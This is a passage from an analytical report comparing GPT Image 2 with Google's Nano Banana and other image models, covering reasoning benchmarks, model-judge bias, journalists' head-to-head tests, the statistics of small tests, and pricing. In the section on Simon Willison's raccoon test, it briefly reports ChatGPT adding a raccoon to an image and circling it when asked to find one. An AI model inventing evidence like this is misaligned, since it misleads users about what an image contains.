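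The scores are low because the researchers looked for failures, so these scores don't mean that GPT Image 2 gets nine out of ten ordinary requests wrong. Hu and colleagues report that its strict score was 74.6% on GenExam, a benchmark with tasks from academic subjects such as history, music and biology.

### Why rewriting the prompts helped

GPT Image 2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's language models, rewrote the prompts first. The image model and the scoring stayed the same.

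The most likely reason is that many of these tasks require a calculation before drawing. A language model can work out that 16 sixes and seven fives make 131 and write those numbers into the prompt, so the image model only has to draw what the prompt describes. The results fit this explanation. The score for hidden calculations rose from 6.5 to 55.8, the largest gain, and the score for constrained text rose from 30.4 to 62.2. But the score for perspective and 3D shapes fell from 18.4 to 12.5, perhaps because geometry is hard to put into words.

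Better wording alone made almost no difference. When Hu and colleagues tried PromptEnhancer-32B, a model designed to rewrite image prompts, the strict score only reached 15.1. GPT-5.6 Sol probably helped because it could solve the problems. It scored 37.5 when it had internet access and drew the pictures itself by writing web page code. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 in the same way, far above every image model.

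ChatGPT's thinking mode also plans a picture before drawing it, so GPT Image 2 might score much higher than 10.2 on GenOlympiad in that mode. GenOlympiad has no separate result for it.

### Edits that require reasoning

*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability with RISEBench++, a set of 1,000 editing tasks. Each task gives the model one or more pictures and an instruction that doesn't fully describe the result. The model may have to show the outcome of a chemical reaction, find a path through a maze-like diagram or complete a pattern.

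Two of Google's language models score each edit from 1 to 5 on three criteria: whether it carries out what the instruction implies, leaves everything else unchanged, and looks plausible in the altered part. An edit passes only if it gets full marks on all three. The table shows the percentage of edits that passed, with English instructions unless the row is labeled otherwise.

| Type of reasoning | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro | Nano Banana 2 | Luma Uni-1 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst |
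|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | 59.5 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| Cause and effect | 64.5 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 57.0 | 69.0 |
| Spatial | 60.5 | 51.5 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 64.0 |
| Logical | 15.0 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 27.0 |
| Counterfactual | 58.0 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 72.0 |
| Several edits in a row | 21.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| **Overall** | 47.8 | 54.6 | 50.8 | 45.2 | 56.6 |
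| **Overall, Chinese instructions** | 46.9 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 55.5 |

GPT Image 2 came fourth with English instructions, behind its successor and both Nano Banana models. Luma AI's Uni-1 beat it only with Chinese instructions.

Most of GPT Image 2's deficit came from the logic tasks. Without them, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 would each have passed about 56% of the English tasks, and Nano Banana Pro about 59%. GPT Image 2 did particularly badly on tasks where it had to work out a rule, such as completing a pattern. It passed 5.2% of these, compared with 27.3% for Nano Banana Pro. When the rule was given, GPT Image 2 passed 21.1% and Nano Banana Pro passed 41.5%.

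GPT Image 2 did better than both Google models on spatial tasks. Its 15.5-point lead over Nano Banana 2 is convincing, but its nine-point lead over Nano Banana Pro could be chance because there were only 200 tasks.

One possible reason for GPT Image 2's small editing lead at Artificial Analysis is that it changed parts of the picture it should have left alone. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst got the highest marks of any model in RISEBench++ for preserving the rest of the picture, so if GPT Image 2 had this weakness, OpenAI had apparently fixed it by September.

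Another editing benchmark, *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), has no results for GPT Image 2 or any other OpenAI image model. Among the 29 models it tested, Nano Banana Pro came first with 3.99 and Nano Banana 2 second with 3.74. The gap between them was widest on instructions that required solving a visual problem, such as finding the best path, where Nano Banana Pro scored 3.61 out of 5 and Nano Banana 2 scored 2.77. This supports the finding that Nano Banana Pro is unusually good at logic for an image model.

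### Spatial questions answered with a picture

A model can also answer a question by producing an image. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Show, Don't Tell*, gave image models 470 spatial problems and had them mark the answers, for example by highlighting where someone could grasp an object or by drawing a route. In most tasks, fixed software converted the marks into coordinates, counts or choices and compared them with the known answers.

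GPT Image 2 scored 54.5, the highest of the 11 image generators, ahead of Nano Banana 2 at 48.6. People scored 87.8. Nano Banana 2 did slightly better on basic perception, such as counting and judging depth, with 72.9 to GPT Image 2's 69.6. GPT Image 2's biggest advantage was in reasoning, such as judging whether an object would fit in a space, where it led 41.8 to 24.9.

Wang and colleagues used GPT Image 2 when designing and testing some of the answer formats. They acknowledge that this may favour formats GPT Image 2 can draw well.

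The ranking also depends on how the answers are read. The researchers took saved pictures from six models and replaced their own software with a single vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and answer in text. They tried three of these, with the following results for the same pictures:

| Reader | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' software | 51.6 | 48.6 | GPT Image 2 |
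| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.7 | 43.4 | GPT Image 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.0 | 44.6 | JoyAI-Image, 46.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40.3 | 40.6 | Seedream 4.5, 41.2 |

Even with the researchers' own software, GPT Image 2's score is lower here than in the main results because missing image files counted as zero. Its lead over Nano Banana 2 shrank with every substitute for that software and disappeared with the last one. JoyAI-Image went from fifth place to first when Qwen2.5-VL-72B read its answers. The researchers' software is probably more reliable because it follows fixed rules for each task, but a lead that depends this much on how the answers are read is weak evidence that GPT Image 2 has better spatial understanding.

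### Lettering and the 99% figure

The origin of the often-repeated claim that GPT Image 2 renders text with 99% accuracy is unclear. The published results closest to that figure don't show that 99% of characters or words are correct.

Text accuracy tests use software to read the lettering in a picture and compare it with the text in the prompt. One, CVTG-2K, has 2,000 prompts that each ask for two to five separate pieces of English text. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey from April 2026, puts leading results at 83% to 87% of words correct, based on reports about models other than GPT Image 2.

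*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on a rival open model, gives GPT Image 2 a score of 0.961 out of 1 on LongText-Bench, which tests text rendering in English and Chinese. The open model HiDream-O1-Image scored 0.979. GPT Image 2 scored nearly the same in both languages, whereas GPT Image 1 had scored 0.956 in English and only 0.619 in Chinese. The benchmark uses only passages of fewer than 100 characters, and the report warns that lettering with visible flaws can still get a high score.

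The best match for the 99% figure is a score of 99.35 in *UltraText Bench* (2026), which tests much longer texts. Its 432 prompts, half English and half Chinese, ask for things like menus, invoices, newspapers and computer code. The text averages 944 characters per picture, spread over four to twelve places. The prompt contains every word, so the model only has to copy the text.

Q-Judger, the model judge from Alibaba's benchmark, gives each picture six ratings from 0 to 100. The average of the correctness and completeness ratings is the fidelity score, which makes up 60% of the total. Legibility makes up 30%, and layout and fit with the scene make up 5% each.

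| Model | Total | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (low) | 99.35 | 99.23 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.00 | 95.90 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 91.45 | 88.92 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 90.21 | 89.69 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | 57.96 | 48.86 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 45.56 | 33.26 |

GPT Image 2 ranked first even at its cheapest setting. Its very large lead over GPT Image 1.5 is consistent with its gains in Arena's text-rendering category. HiDream-O1-Image, which had beaten GPT Image 2 on short passages, did badly on long ones.

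But 99.35 is a rating, not a percentage of correct characters. The judge isn't instructed to count mistakes, and its ratings can be odd. One menu got 10 for correctness and 100 for completeness, which gave it a fidelity score of 55. An image of code got full marks despite visible defects in some small characters. Ten people also helped evaluate the judge's scores, but *UltraText Bench* doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge.

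83.6% of GPT Image 2's pictures scored 100 on all six ratings. Either the test is too easy for the best models or the judge misses small errors, and either problem would make the 2.35-point lead over Nano Banana 2 hard to interpret.

The hardest English prompts average 2,387 characters, so even if 99% of characters really were correct, each image would have about 24 wrong ones, and in an invoice one of them could be in the total.

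Copying supplied text is also much easier than composing it. GPT Image 2's strict score for text in GenOlympiad was only 20.8, because the model may have to write the words itself and make them follow a rule.

### Mistakes and favouritism by model judges

A model judge can misread lettering by silently correcting a misspelled word, and it can also miscount. Hu and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 117 hard questions that required locating something in the picture. The judge agreed with the annotators 68.4% of the time when asked only for the answer, and 91.5% of the time when boxes and guide lines were drawn first.

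The judge agreed with the annotators on 95.3% of a broader set of 365 questions. It failed 13 answers that they had passed and passed only four that they had failed, so GenOlympiad's scores are probably slightly too low. A task has 2.2 hard questions on average, and one error by the judge is enough to change the task's strict score, so the judge may misscore close to one task in ten.

Bias toward a company's own models is a more serious concern when comparing OpenAI and Google. A judge and an image model from the same company may have been trained on similar data, and the company may even have used the judge to train the image model. The judge could then give higher scores to that model's typical style or miss its typical mistakes. Google's models judged the images in both tests where Nano Banana Pro beat GPT Image 2.

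There is little sign that judges' bias toward their own companies' models decided the results. When Hu and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or GPT-4.1, each gave the same answer as Google's model 96.7% of the time. In RISEBench++, Google's judges ranked OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first. Alibaba's Q-Judger ranked GPT Image 2 first for lettering and Alibaba's own Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro fourth.

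The evidence for RISEBench++ is weaker. Yang and colleagues chose their judges by comparing six candidates with four human annotators, but the 200 edits in that comparison came only from Nano Banana Pro and an Alibaba model, so a bias against OpenAI's pictures wouldn't have shown up. The chosen judges' rank correlation with people was 0.84 for carrying out the instruction, 0.61 for preserving the rest of the picture and only 0.41 for plausibility. Since an edit needs full marks on all three, an unreliable plausibility mark can fail an edit that solved the problem correctly.

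### Winning votes while failing checks

Nano Banana Pro scored highest of any image model on GenOlympiad but ranked only in the middle on the three public voting boards that Hu and colleagues compared with that benchmark. It was an exception, since models rated higher on those boards generally did better on GenOlympiad too.

GPT Image 2 could win most votes against Nano Banana Pro even on GenOlympiad's own prompts. Out of 100 prompts, Nano Banana Pro would meet every condition in about 24 and GPT Image 2 in about ten. If Nano Banana Pro also succeeds on those ten, there are 14 prompts where only Nano Banana Pro is right, and careful voters would choose it every time. On the other 86, both models are right or both are wrong, so voters would decide on something else, such as looks. If they prefer GPT Image 2's picture in 70% of those cases, it wins about 60 of the 100 votes.

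The 70% figure is invented, but there is some evidence that OpenAI's pictures look better. In GenOlympiad, GPT-4.1 rated the pictures' beauty out of 10, giving GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst 5.51 and Nano Banana Pro 5.08. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, so it may have been biased. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures with code, met far more of the conditions than Sunburst or Nano Banana Pro but scored only 4.61 for beauty.

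## Journalists' side-by-side tests against Nano Banana and others

Journalists who compared GPT Image 2 with Nano Banana 2 soon after its launch were almost evenly split. Across four tests with 23 prompts, the reviewers preferred GPT Image 2 11 times and Nano Banana 2 nine times, and called three ties. That is far too few prompts to rank the models. The reviewers' comments are more useful than their scores because they describe what decided a round, such as a missing reflection or an invented headline.

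### The tests and their verdicts

The four tests covered different mixes of image editing and generation. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Gemini Nano Banana 2*, from the photography site PhotoWorkout, compares four photo edits and two new pictures. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs. Nano Banana* uses seven prompts, all for new pictures, while TechRadar's *I compared ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Google's Nano Banana 2* covers only edits. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Nano Banana 2* for the technology site eWeek, tested both edits and new pictures.

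In July, Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* (2026) and TechRadar's *I tested Meta's new AI image generator against ChatGPT* added Meta's new generator, Muse Image, to the comparisons. In August, after users complained about Google's model, TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* again compared OpenAI with Google.

| Test | Date (2026) | GPT Image 2's rivals | Prompts | Wins, losses and ties for GPT Image 2 | Overall verdict |
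|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoWorkout | 22 April | Nano Banana 2 | 6 | 2–2–2 | Google for editing photos, OpenAI for layouts |
| Tom's Guide | April | Nano Banana 2 | 7 | 4–3–0 | GPT Image 2 |
| TechRadar, first test | April or May | Nano Banana 2 | 4 | 3–0–1 | GPT Image 2 |
| Ticong, eWeek | 6 May | Nano Banana 2 | 6 | 2–4–0 | Depends on the task |
| Digital Trends | 9 July | Nano Banana 2, Muse Image | 5 | No score | No winner |
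| TechRadar, July test | 13 July | Nano Banana 2, Muse Image | 5 | No score | GPT Image 2 |
| TechRadar, August test | 5 August | Nano Banana 2 | 3 | No score | GPT Image 2 |

None of these tests included Nano Banana Pro, which beat GPT Image 2 in the hardest fixed-prompt benchmarks. The journalists therefore compared OpenAI's best image model at the time with the cheaper of Google's two leading models.

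GPT Image 2 won 11 of the 20 rounds that had a winner, or 55%. The margin of error is about ±22 percentage points, so the result is consistent with both an even match and the 66% win rate expected from Arena's June ratings.

The technology site ZDNET found a wider gap in a nine-part test in late April, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI’s latest image model appears to have closed a major gap*. ChatGPT scored 97%, while Nano Banana scored 85% after losing points for straying from the prompt and for its lettering. These percentages come from one reviewer's marking scheme, so they can't be converted into a win rate.

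### Photorealism

Nano Banana 2's three wins at Tom's Guide were all for scenes meant to look like photographs. One prompt asked for a drop of mercury landing on black marble, with the reflection of a window. GPT Image 2 produced a believable splash but omitted the reflection, while Nano Banana 2 showed the window reflected in both the mercury and the marble.

Another prompt was for a violinist's hands with all ten fingers visible. Nano Banana 2 drew ten, in plausible playing positions. The reviewer pointed out no fault in GPT Image 2's hands and praised the grip on the bow, so it is less clear why that model lost. The third prompt was for a birthday party for dogs, with a golden retriever supervising from the corner like a parent. Nano Banana 2 set the retriever apart from the guests, while GPT Image 2's picture looked to the reviewer like a generic dog party.

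In TechRadar's August test, GPT Image 2 produced more realistic images than Nano Banana 2. Its dragon looked as if a passer-by had photographed it from an odd angle, while Nano Banana 2's looked posed against a scenic background. In a café scene with a couple in their fifties, Nano Banana 2 drew two buses that seemed to face each other in traffic, and the reflections of the café's lights looked wrong. GPT Image 2's café had less detail but no obvious mistakes. The reviewer found it harder to choose between the two pictures of an English breakfast, though the menu in Nano Banana 2's picture contained nonsense words.

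Ticong also tested a prompt for a café seen through a rainy window and preferred Nano Banana 2's image. Both pictures were convincing, but Nano Banana 2 made the coffee cup a clearer focal point, and GPT Image 2 added things the prompt hadn't mentioned. Ticong preferred GPT Image 2 for the other photographic scene, a city photographed to look like a miniature model. Nano Banana 2's city was more realistic, but the prompt called for something toy-like.

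Digital Trends preferred Nano Banana 2 and Muse Image for a street-food scene in Manila. Both included plastic stools, wet pavement, motorcycles and steam. The reviewer complained that all three models made places look too clean and expensive, and often gave them a warm yellow tint.

### Lettering, diagrams and layout

GPT Image 2 won most clearly on images that needed a specific layout. PhotoWorkout asked for a diagram of the exposure triangle, which shows how a camera's aperture, shutter speed and light sensitivity work together. The prompt specified three icons in a triangle, with an example value under each. GPT Image 2 followed the layout and drew lines between the icons. Nano Banana 2 got the icons and values right but stacked them vertically.

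PhotoWorkout also asked for a magazine cover with a title, a tagline and an issue line. GPT Image 2 included only those three pieces of text, while Nano Banana 2 added four headlines. In TechRadar's July test, Nano Banana 2 also added extra label text to a drinks advertisement. For a garden-party invitation in the same test, the reviewer preferred GPT Image 2 because its lettering looked like part of the design.

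Nano Banana 2 won Ticong's layout test. The prompt described the top section of a business website, with text on the left and an illustration on the right. Nano Banana 2 drew that section, while GPT Image 2 expanded it into a page with navigation and dashboard graphics.

Lettering rarely decided a round. In Digital Trends' test, all three models made readable posters for an imaginary café, but GPT Image 2 did worst because it failed three times and worked only after the reviewer started a new chat.

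A launch-day test by the software developer Simon Willison shows how much the API settings can matter. In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, Willison (2026) asked several models for a crowded "Where's Waldo" picture with a raccoon holding an amateur radio. He couldn't find a raccoon in GPT Image 2's first attempt, made at the default settings. When he tried again at high quality and 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, there was one at the bottom left.

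Nano Banana 2 had put its raccoon in plain view at an amateur radio booth. Willison called Nano Banana Pro's result by far the worst, an oversized raccoon in the middle with an ugly white border. He concluded that OpenAI had taken the lead from Google for the moment. But he changed quality and size together and reported only one picture for each setup, so the second result could be due to either setting or to luck.

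Checking such a picture with AI is risky too. When someone asked ChatGPT to circle the raccoon in a picture where Willison hadn't found one, it added a raccoon and circled that.

### Whether unrequested extras count as a fault

The reviewers disagreed about what to do when a model adds something useful that nobody asked for. No two of them used the same prompt, but one round at Tom's Guide shows the effect of the disagreement. The prompt was:

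- a cutaway diagram of a pocket watch the size of a small cottage;
- tiny engineers working on the gears, some inside the watch and some outside;
- rope ladders connecting them.

The reviewer said Nano Banana 2's illustration met every spatial requirement and had clear labels. GPT Image 2 also drew small diagrams of each floor, and it won the round because the reviewer thought those diagrams "added value" and its picture looked better.

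Ticong took the opposite view of the website design, where GPT Image 2's additions looked impressive but made the result a worse match for the request. If Tom's Guide had applied that standard to the pocket watch, Nano Banana 2 would probably have won the round and the whole test 4–3. If Ticong had rewarded useful extras in the website design, eWeek's score would have been 3–3.

Both standards are reasonable, since someone looking for ideas may welcome the extra diagrams, but a designer with an approved layout has to remove them. Nano Banana 2 can also add unrequested content, and it was the model that made up headlines for PhotoWorkout's magazine cover.

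### Product photos

The product tests seem to contradict each other, although the reviewers had similar tastes. Ticong asked for wireless headphones on a pure white background, with studio lighting and a soft shadow. He preferred Nano Banana 2's image for its more realistic materials and better angle. He thought GPT Image 2's headphones looked polished, but too much like a catalogue render.

TechRadar gave GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 a photo of Apple's AirPods and asked for an attractive real-world setting. Both models placed the AirPods on a desk. GPT Image 2 won because sunlight fell unevenly across the wood in its image and the AirPods picked up reflections from nearby objects. Nano Banana 2's image looked like a polished product shoot, and the background contained earphone cases that didn't belong to AirPods.

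Both reviewers marked down the glossier picture, which came from OpenAI's model in the first test and Google's in the second. One picture per model isn't enough to tell which model is glossier in general. The prompts also differed, since Ticong wanted a new picture and TechRadar wanted an edit that preserved a real product.

Digital Trends asked all three generators for "open-ear wireless earbuds", an unusual design that leaves the ear canal uncovered, and each produced generic earbuds.

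### Portraits from a photograph

Ticong gave both models a casual outdoor portrait and asked for a professional headshot with the same face and expression. Nano Banana 2 won with a cleaner background and softer light. GPT Image 2's angled pose and warmer lighting suited a magazine profile better than a company website. When Ticong asked the models to move a different man into a modern office, GPT Image 2 narrowly won because its lighting and depth matched the new setting better.

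GPT Image 2 won both portrait rounds at TechRadar. In a portrait set in a park at sunset, its shadows matched the direction of the sun, and the reviewer's chair seemed to rest on the path. Nano Banana 2 smoothed his face and lit it too evenly for such strong sunlight. When he then asked for a "more cinematic and dramatic" version, GPT Image 2 kept a studio look, while Nano Banana 2 changed the camera angle and put him in a dim room with books and wood panelling.

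One explanation for GPT Image 2's weak editing score at Artificial Analysis was that it changes parts of a picture it should leave alone. The headshot fits that explanation, but Nano Banana 2 made the bigger changes in TechRadar's test, though the request was vague. A user on Google's developer forum also complains, in the thread *Nano banana 2 performance*, that Nano Banana 2 tries to alter the submitted photo. The press tests therefore give little reason to think that this fault is worse in GPT Image 2.

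### Other edits

PhotoWorkout gave Nano Banana 2 two wins in editing, the stronger one for turning a photo into a pencil sketch. The photo showed the white edge of a building against a blue sky. Nano Banana 2 produced a clean architectural drawing with visible hatching, while GPT Image 2 lost the building and returned an abstract shaded shape.

The reviewer suggested that GPT Image 2's reasoning led it not to copy the photo. That is doubtful, because PhotoWorkout used the API, where GPT Image 2 has no setting for thinking. A simpler explanation is that the photo contained little besides a few edges. PhotoWorkout kept only the first response, so the failure may also have been a one-off.

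Nano Banana 2's other win, for replacing a portrait's background with studio white, is weaker. Both models removed the background cleanly, so the round looks like a tie apart from resolution. Nano Banana 2 won mainly because its file was about 1,500 pixels wide, compared with 1,024 for GPT Image 2. PhotoWorkout treated 1,024 pixels as GPT Image 2's limit, but it had chosen that size itself, and Willison had made a much larger picture with the same model a day earlier.

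GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 tied when PhotoWorkout asked them to add a croissant to a photo of a coffee cup. Nano Banana 2's croissant had more detail, and GPT Image 2's blended well with the light. TechRadar also called a draw after asking both models to make a green lawn look autumnal, though the reviewer's description seems to favour GPT Image 2. He wrote that GPT Image 2 scattered the leaves more naturally, while Nano Banana 2 spread them too evenly and left some trees unchanged.

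### Illustration and storytelling

In Tom's Guide's test, GPT Image 2 won the round for an illustrated market on Mars with a crowded scene. Nano Banana 2's version had a more convincing red landscape and a more prominent Earth in the sky, which the prompt had mentioned. The reviewer justified the choice by quoting a request for "many small characters and props", but those words aren't in the published prompt. The test ended 4–3, so a different decision in this round could have changed the overall winner.

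GPT Image 2 also won a round with an origami crane whose shadow had to look like an eagle. Nano Banana 2's eagle was sharper, but GPT Image 2's shadow seemed to come from the crane more naturally. PhotoWorkout judged a watercolour of an old camera to be a tie. Both models kept the lettering on the camera legible, so the choice depended on whether one preferred Nano Banana 2's warmer colours or GPT Image 2's cooler ones.

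TechRadar's July test included a four-panel comic about a robot that makes pancakes. GPT Image 2's strip was the funniest and easy to follow, Nano Banana 2's had the cleanest drawing, and Muse Image gave the pancake a speech balloon. Muse Image won the last prompt, which combined a 1940s detective story with a children's cartoon about a missing cookie. Its dog detective and visual jokes suited both halves of the request. GPT Image 2 told the story clearly, and Nano Banana 2 had the best film-noir atmosphere but was less funny.

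### Complaints that Nano Banana 2 had got worse

By August, some Reddit users were saying that Nano Banana 2's pictures had become flat or cartoonish. TechRadar found similar complaints going back to May, although Google hadn't announced any change to the image model since February.

An app can produce different pictures even if its image model stays the same. In Gemini, a language model interprets the request before Nano Banana 2 generates the image. Google released a new language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in July, and also changed how the app selects and coordinates its models. TechRadar suggested that a change in how prompts are interpreted could explain what users had noticed, though not the complaints from before July.

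Rewritten prompts sharply raised GPT Image 2.5's score on GenOlympiad, though the effect on a picture of a dragon would probably be smaller.

TechRadar's three prompts couldn't show whether Nano Banana 2 had declined, because they compared its August pictures with ChatGPT's. Detecting a decline would require running the same prompts in different months, with several pictures each time. The reviewer thought it more likely that ChatGPT had improved and made Google's pictures look worse by comparison. The earliest complaints he found date from the month after GPT Image 2's launch, which fits that explanation.

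Arena's ratings also show little sign of a decline, since Nano Banana 2's score in multi-image editing barely changed between April and November. But old votes still count towards a rating, and Arena may not use the same setup as the Gemini app, so a change to the app could fail to show up in the ratings.

Announced updates also make press tests outdated. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) found no overall winner across four tests in September, but it tested GPT Image 2's successor. After Google released Nano Banana 2.1 in October, TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* described the two as surprisingly close. OpenAI had released GPT Image 2.5 by then, so that result probably doesn't apply to GPT Image 2 either.

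### How easily equal models produce a 5–2 score

In Tom's Guide's *I just tested the new ChatGPT Images vs. Google Nano Banana*, an earlier test by the same reviewer, Google's model beat GPT Image 2's predecessor 5–2. But Arena's voters rated GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, apparently the two models in that test, about equally.

Suppose two models are equally good, so that each has a 50% chance of winning any prompt. Seven prompts then have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 equally likely sequences of winners. For a 5–2 score, the losing model must win exactly two of the seven prompts, and there are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 ways to choose which two. Either model could be the loser, which makes 42 sequences. The other scores work the same way:

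| Score, whichever model wins | Sequences out of 128 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 70 | 55% |
| 5–2 | 42 | 33% |
| 6–1 | 14 | 11% |
| 7–0 | 2 | 2% |

Equal models would therefore finish 5–2 in a third of such tests, and 5–2 or wider in 45%. The scores from spring 2026 are no more conclusive. With six prompts, equal models would finish 4–2 or wider 69% of the time. In a quarter of tests with three decided rounds, one of two equal models would win all three, as GPT Image 2 did at TechRadar.

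Small tests can also miss a real difference. If GPT Image 2 has a 66% chance of winning each prompt, it would still lose a seven-prompt test 18% of the time. At that win rate, a reviewer would need about 40 prompts, not counting ties, before a typical result could rule out an even match.

### One judge and unknown settings

The reviewers also usually knew which model had made each picture, a problem that more prompts wouldn't solve. Only TechRadar reported a blind check. Its reviewer showed pictures to a couple of friends and told them that only one was digitally altered, when both were. They consistently took GPT Image 2's for the real one. This supports his view that its edits looked more natural, but the check involved only two or so people and didn't test which picture followed the instructions better.

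Each reviewer also chose the prompts, and that choice can decide the winner. In PhotoWorkout's test, Google won two of the four edits and tied the other two, while OpenAI won both layout tasks. With four layouts and two edits, GPT Image 2 might well have come out ahead.

PhotoWorkout documented its method best. It used the API, set GPT Image 2 to high quality and published the first picture each model returned. Tom's Guide, Ticong and TechRadar don't say whether they used the first picture or chose among several.

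Those three reviews also don't mention whether thinking mode was on. If the reviewers left the app on its default, they probably tested instant mode. Their results may understate what GPT Image 2 could do with diagrams and complicated layouts, and may not reflect the quality settings used on the leaderboards.

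## Price, speed and refused requests

GPT Image 2's price depends almost entirely on the quality setting. At high quality it cost far more than its closest rivals, but at medium quality, the setting Arena rated, it was cheaper than both Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. It was slow. One site that times its own requests measured about a minute per picture, roughly four times as long as newer Google models took.

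### What the high setting buys

Artificial Analysis lists each model's rating alongside the price its developer charges through its own API for 1,000 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The table shows what 10,000 product images would cost and how often the firm's panel would prefer GPT Image 2's picture to each rival's, both calculated from the late-September leaderboard.

| Model | Price per 1,000 images | Price of 10,000 | Saving against GPT Image 2 | GPT Image 2's expected win rate |
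|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (high) | $211 | $2,110 | – | – |
| Nano Banana Pro | $134 | $1,340 | $770 | 60% |
| Nano Banana 2 | $67 | $670 | $1,440 | 57% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | $60 | $600 | $1,510 | 53% |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | $39 | $389 | $1,721 | 53% |
| Muse Image | $10 | $100 | $2,010 | 58% |

GPT Image 2 would win about 5,700 of the 10,000 comparisons against Nano Banana 2, or about 700 more than the 5,000 an equally good model would win. The extra $1,440 works out to roughly $2 per additional win. Against MAI-Image-2.6, it would win about 330 more than an equally good model, and the extra $1,721 works out to over $5 per additional win.

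A buyer could also spend the difference on more attempts. Three Nano Banana 2 pictures cost about 20 cents, slightly less than one from GPT Image 2 at high quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, Nano Banana 2 has a strength of 0.76 relative to GPT Image 2's strength of 1. If we extend the model to a choice among four pictures, the three from Nano Banana 2 have a combined strength of 2.29, so one of them would be the favourite 70% of the time (2.29 / 3.29).

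The real figure is probably lower, because three pictures from one model tend to share the same mistakes. Somebody also has to look through 30,000 pictures, which takes about 42 hours at five seconds each and would cost most companies more than they saved. But for a single advertisement, three cheap attempts are probably better value.

By September there was little reason to pay $211 per thousand images for GPT Image 2, because GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at its maximum setting cost the same and was rated 24 points higher.

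### Matching a rank with its price

Arena tested GPT Image 2 at the medium setting, so the $211 figure is not the price of the setting Arena ranked. The 10,000 square images would cost $530 at OpenAI's medium price of $53 per thousand, or $60 at low quality.

The next table pairs the medium price with Arena's text-to-image ratings from August. The Google ratings come from *Nano Banana 2*, a page about the model on the Iranian reference site rgb.ir, and the rivals' prices come from the September board.

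| Model | Arena rating | Price per 1,000 images | GPT Image 2's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (medium) | 1,381 | $53 | – |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1,336 | $39 | 56% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,264 | $67 | 66% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,246 | $134 | 69% |

Arena's voters preferred GPT Image 2 to Google's two models, and it was also cheaper. Only Microsoft's model offered a significant saving. Arena's Google entries may have cost more than the table shows, since the top one at launch had web search switched on and $67 is Google's price at 1K resolution.

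The Arena rating is for GPT Image 2's medium setting, which costs $53, and the Artificial Analysis rating is for the high setting, which costs $211. Pairing the Arena rating with $211 makes the version people voted for look four times as expensive as it was. If the Artificial Analysis rating is paired with $53, the medium setting gets credit for votes that only the high setting received. Neither board rated the low setting, although *UltraText Bench* ranked it first for copying long texts.

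It is also unclear how much quality improves from medium to high, which is four times the price, because neither board tested both. Joe (2026) ran a small test on launch day for the SimpleMetrics blog post *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high*. He found high the most polished but much slower, and recommended medium for most production work. That seems sensible, though one blogger's test isn't enough to estimate a win rate.

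### Shape, size and edits

The square format used in these comparisons makes GPT Image 2 look unusually expensive. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens, the units in which the model produces a picture. A square picture takes about 7,000 tokens at high quality, 1,800 at medium and 200 at low. Some larger formats take fewer tokens than a square of the same quality, so a high-quality picture of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels costs $0.165, compared with $0.211 for the square, even though it has 50% more pixels.

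At high quality, GPT Image 2 costs 59% more than GPT Image 1.5 for a square picture but about 18% less for a portrait or landscape one. Generating the 10,000 product images in portrait instead of square format would cut the bill from $2,110 to $1,650.

Very large pictures cost more, but not in proportion to their size. Segmind's *GPT Image 2 Pricing* (2026), a reseller's record of its charges the day after launch, lists $0.41 for a high-quality picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels and $0.22 for one of 1,024 by 1,024, although the larger picture has about eight times as many pixels.

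Edits cost more than these prices suggest, because OpenAI also charges for the pictures a customer supplies. Developers can't reduce this charge by lowering the input fidelity, since GPT Image 2 always processes supplied pictures at high fidelity. A shop that wants new backgrounds for 10,000 real product photos would therefore need to budget more than the table's total. OpenAI does halve its price for requests sent through its batch service, which suits large jobs that aren't urgent.

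### BudgetPixel's voting board

BudgetPixel, which sells access to many companies' image models, runs a blind voting site that also records speed, failures and refusals. Its *GPT Image 2 in the AI Image Arena* (2026) ranks GPT Image 2 third of 25 models on 12 October, with a rating of 1,577 (interval 1,565 to 1,588) from 3,879 votes. The model stopped receiving votes that day because only the 20 newest models compete.

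It faced GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst most often, with 129 wins, 166 losses and 39 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, it took 44% of those votes, close to the 47% expected from the Artificial Analysis ratings.

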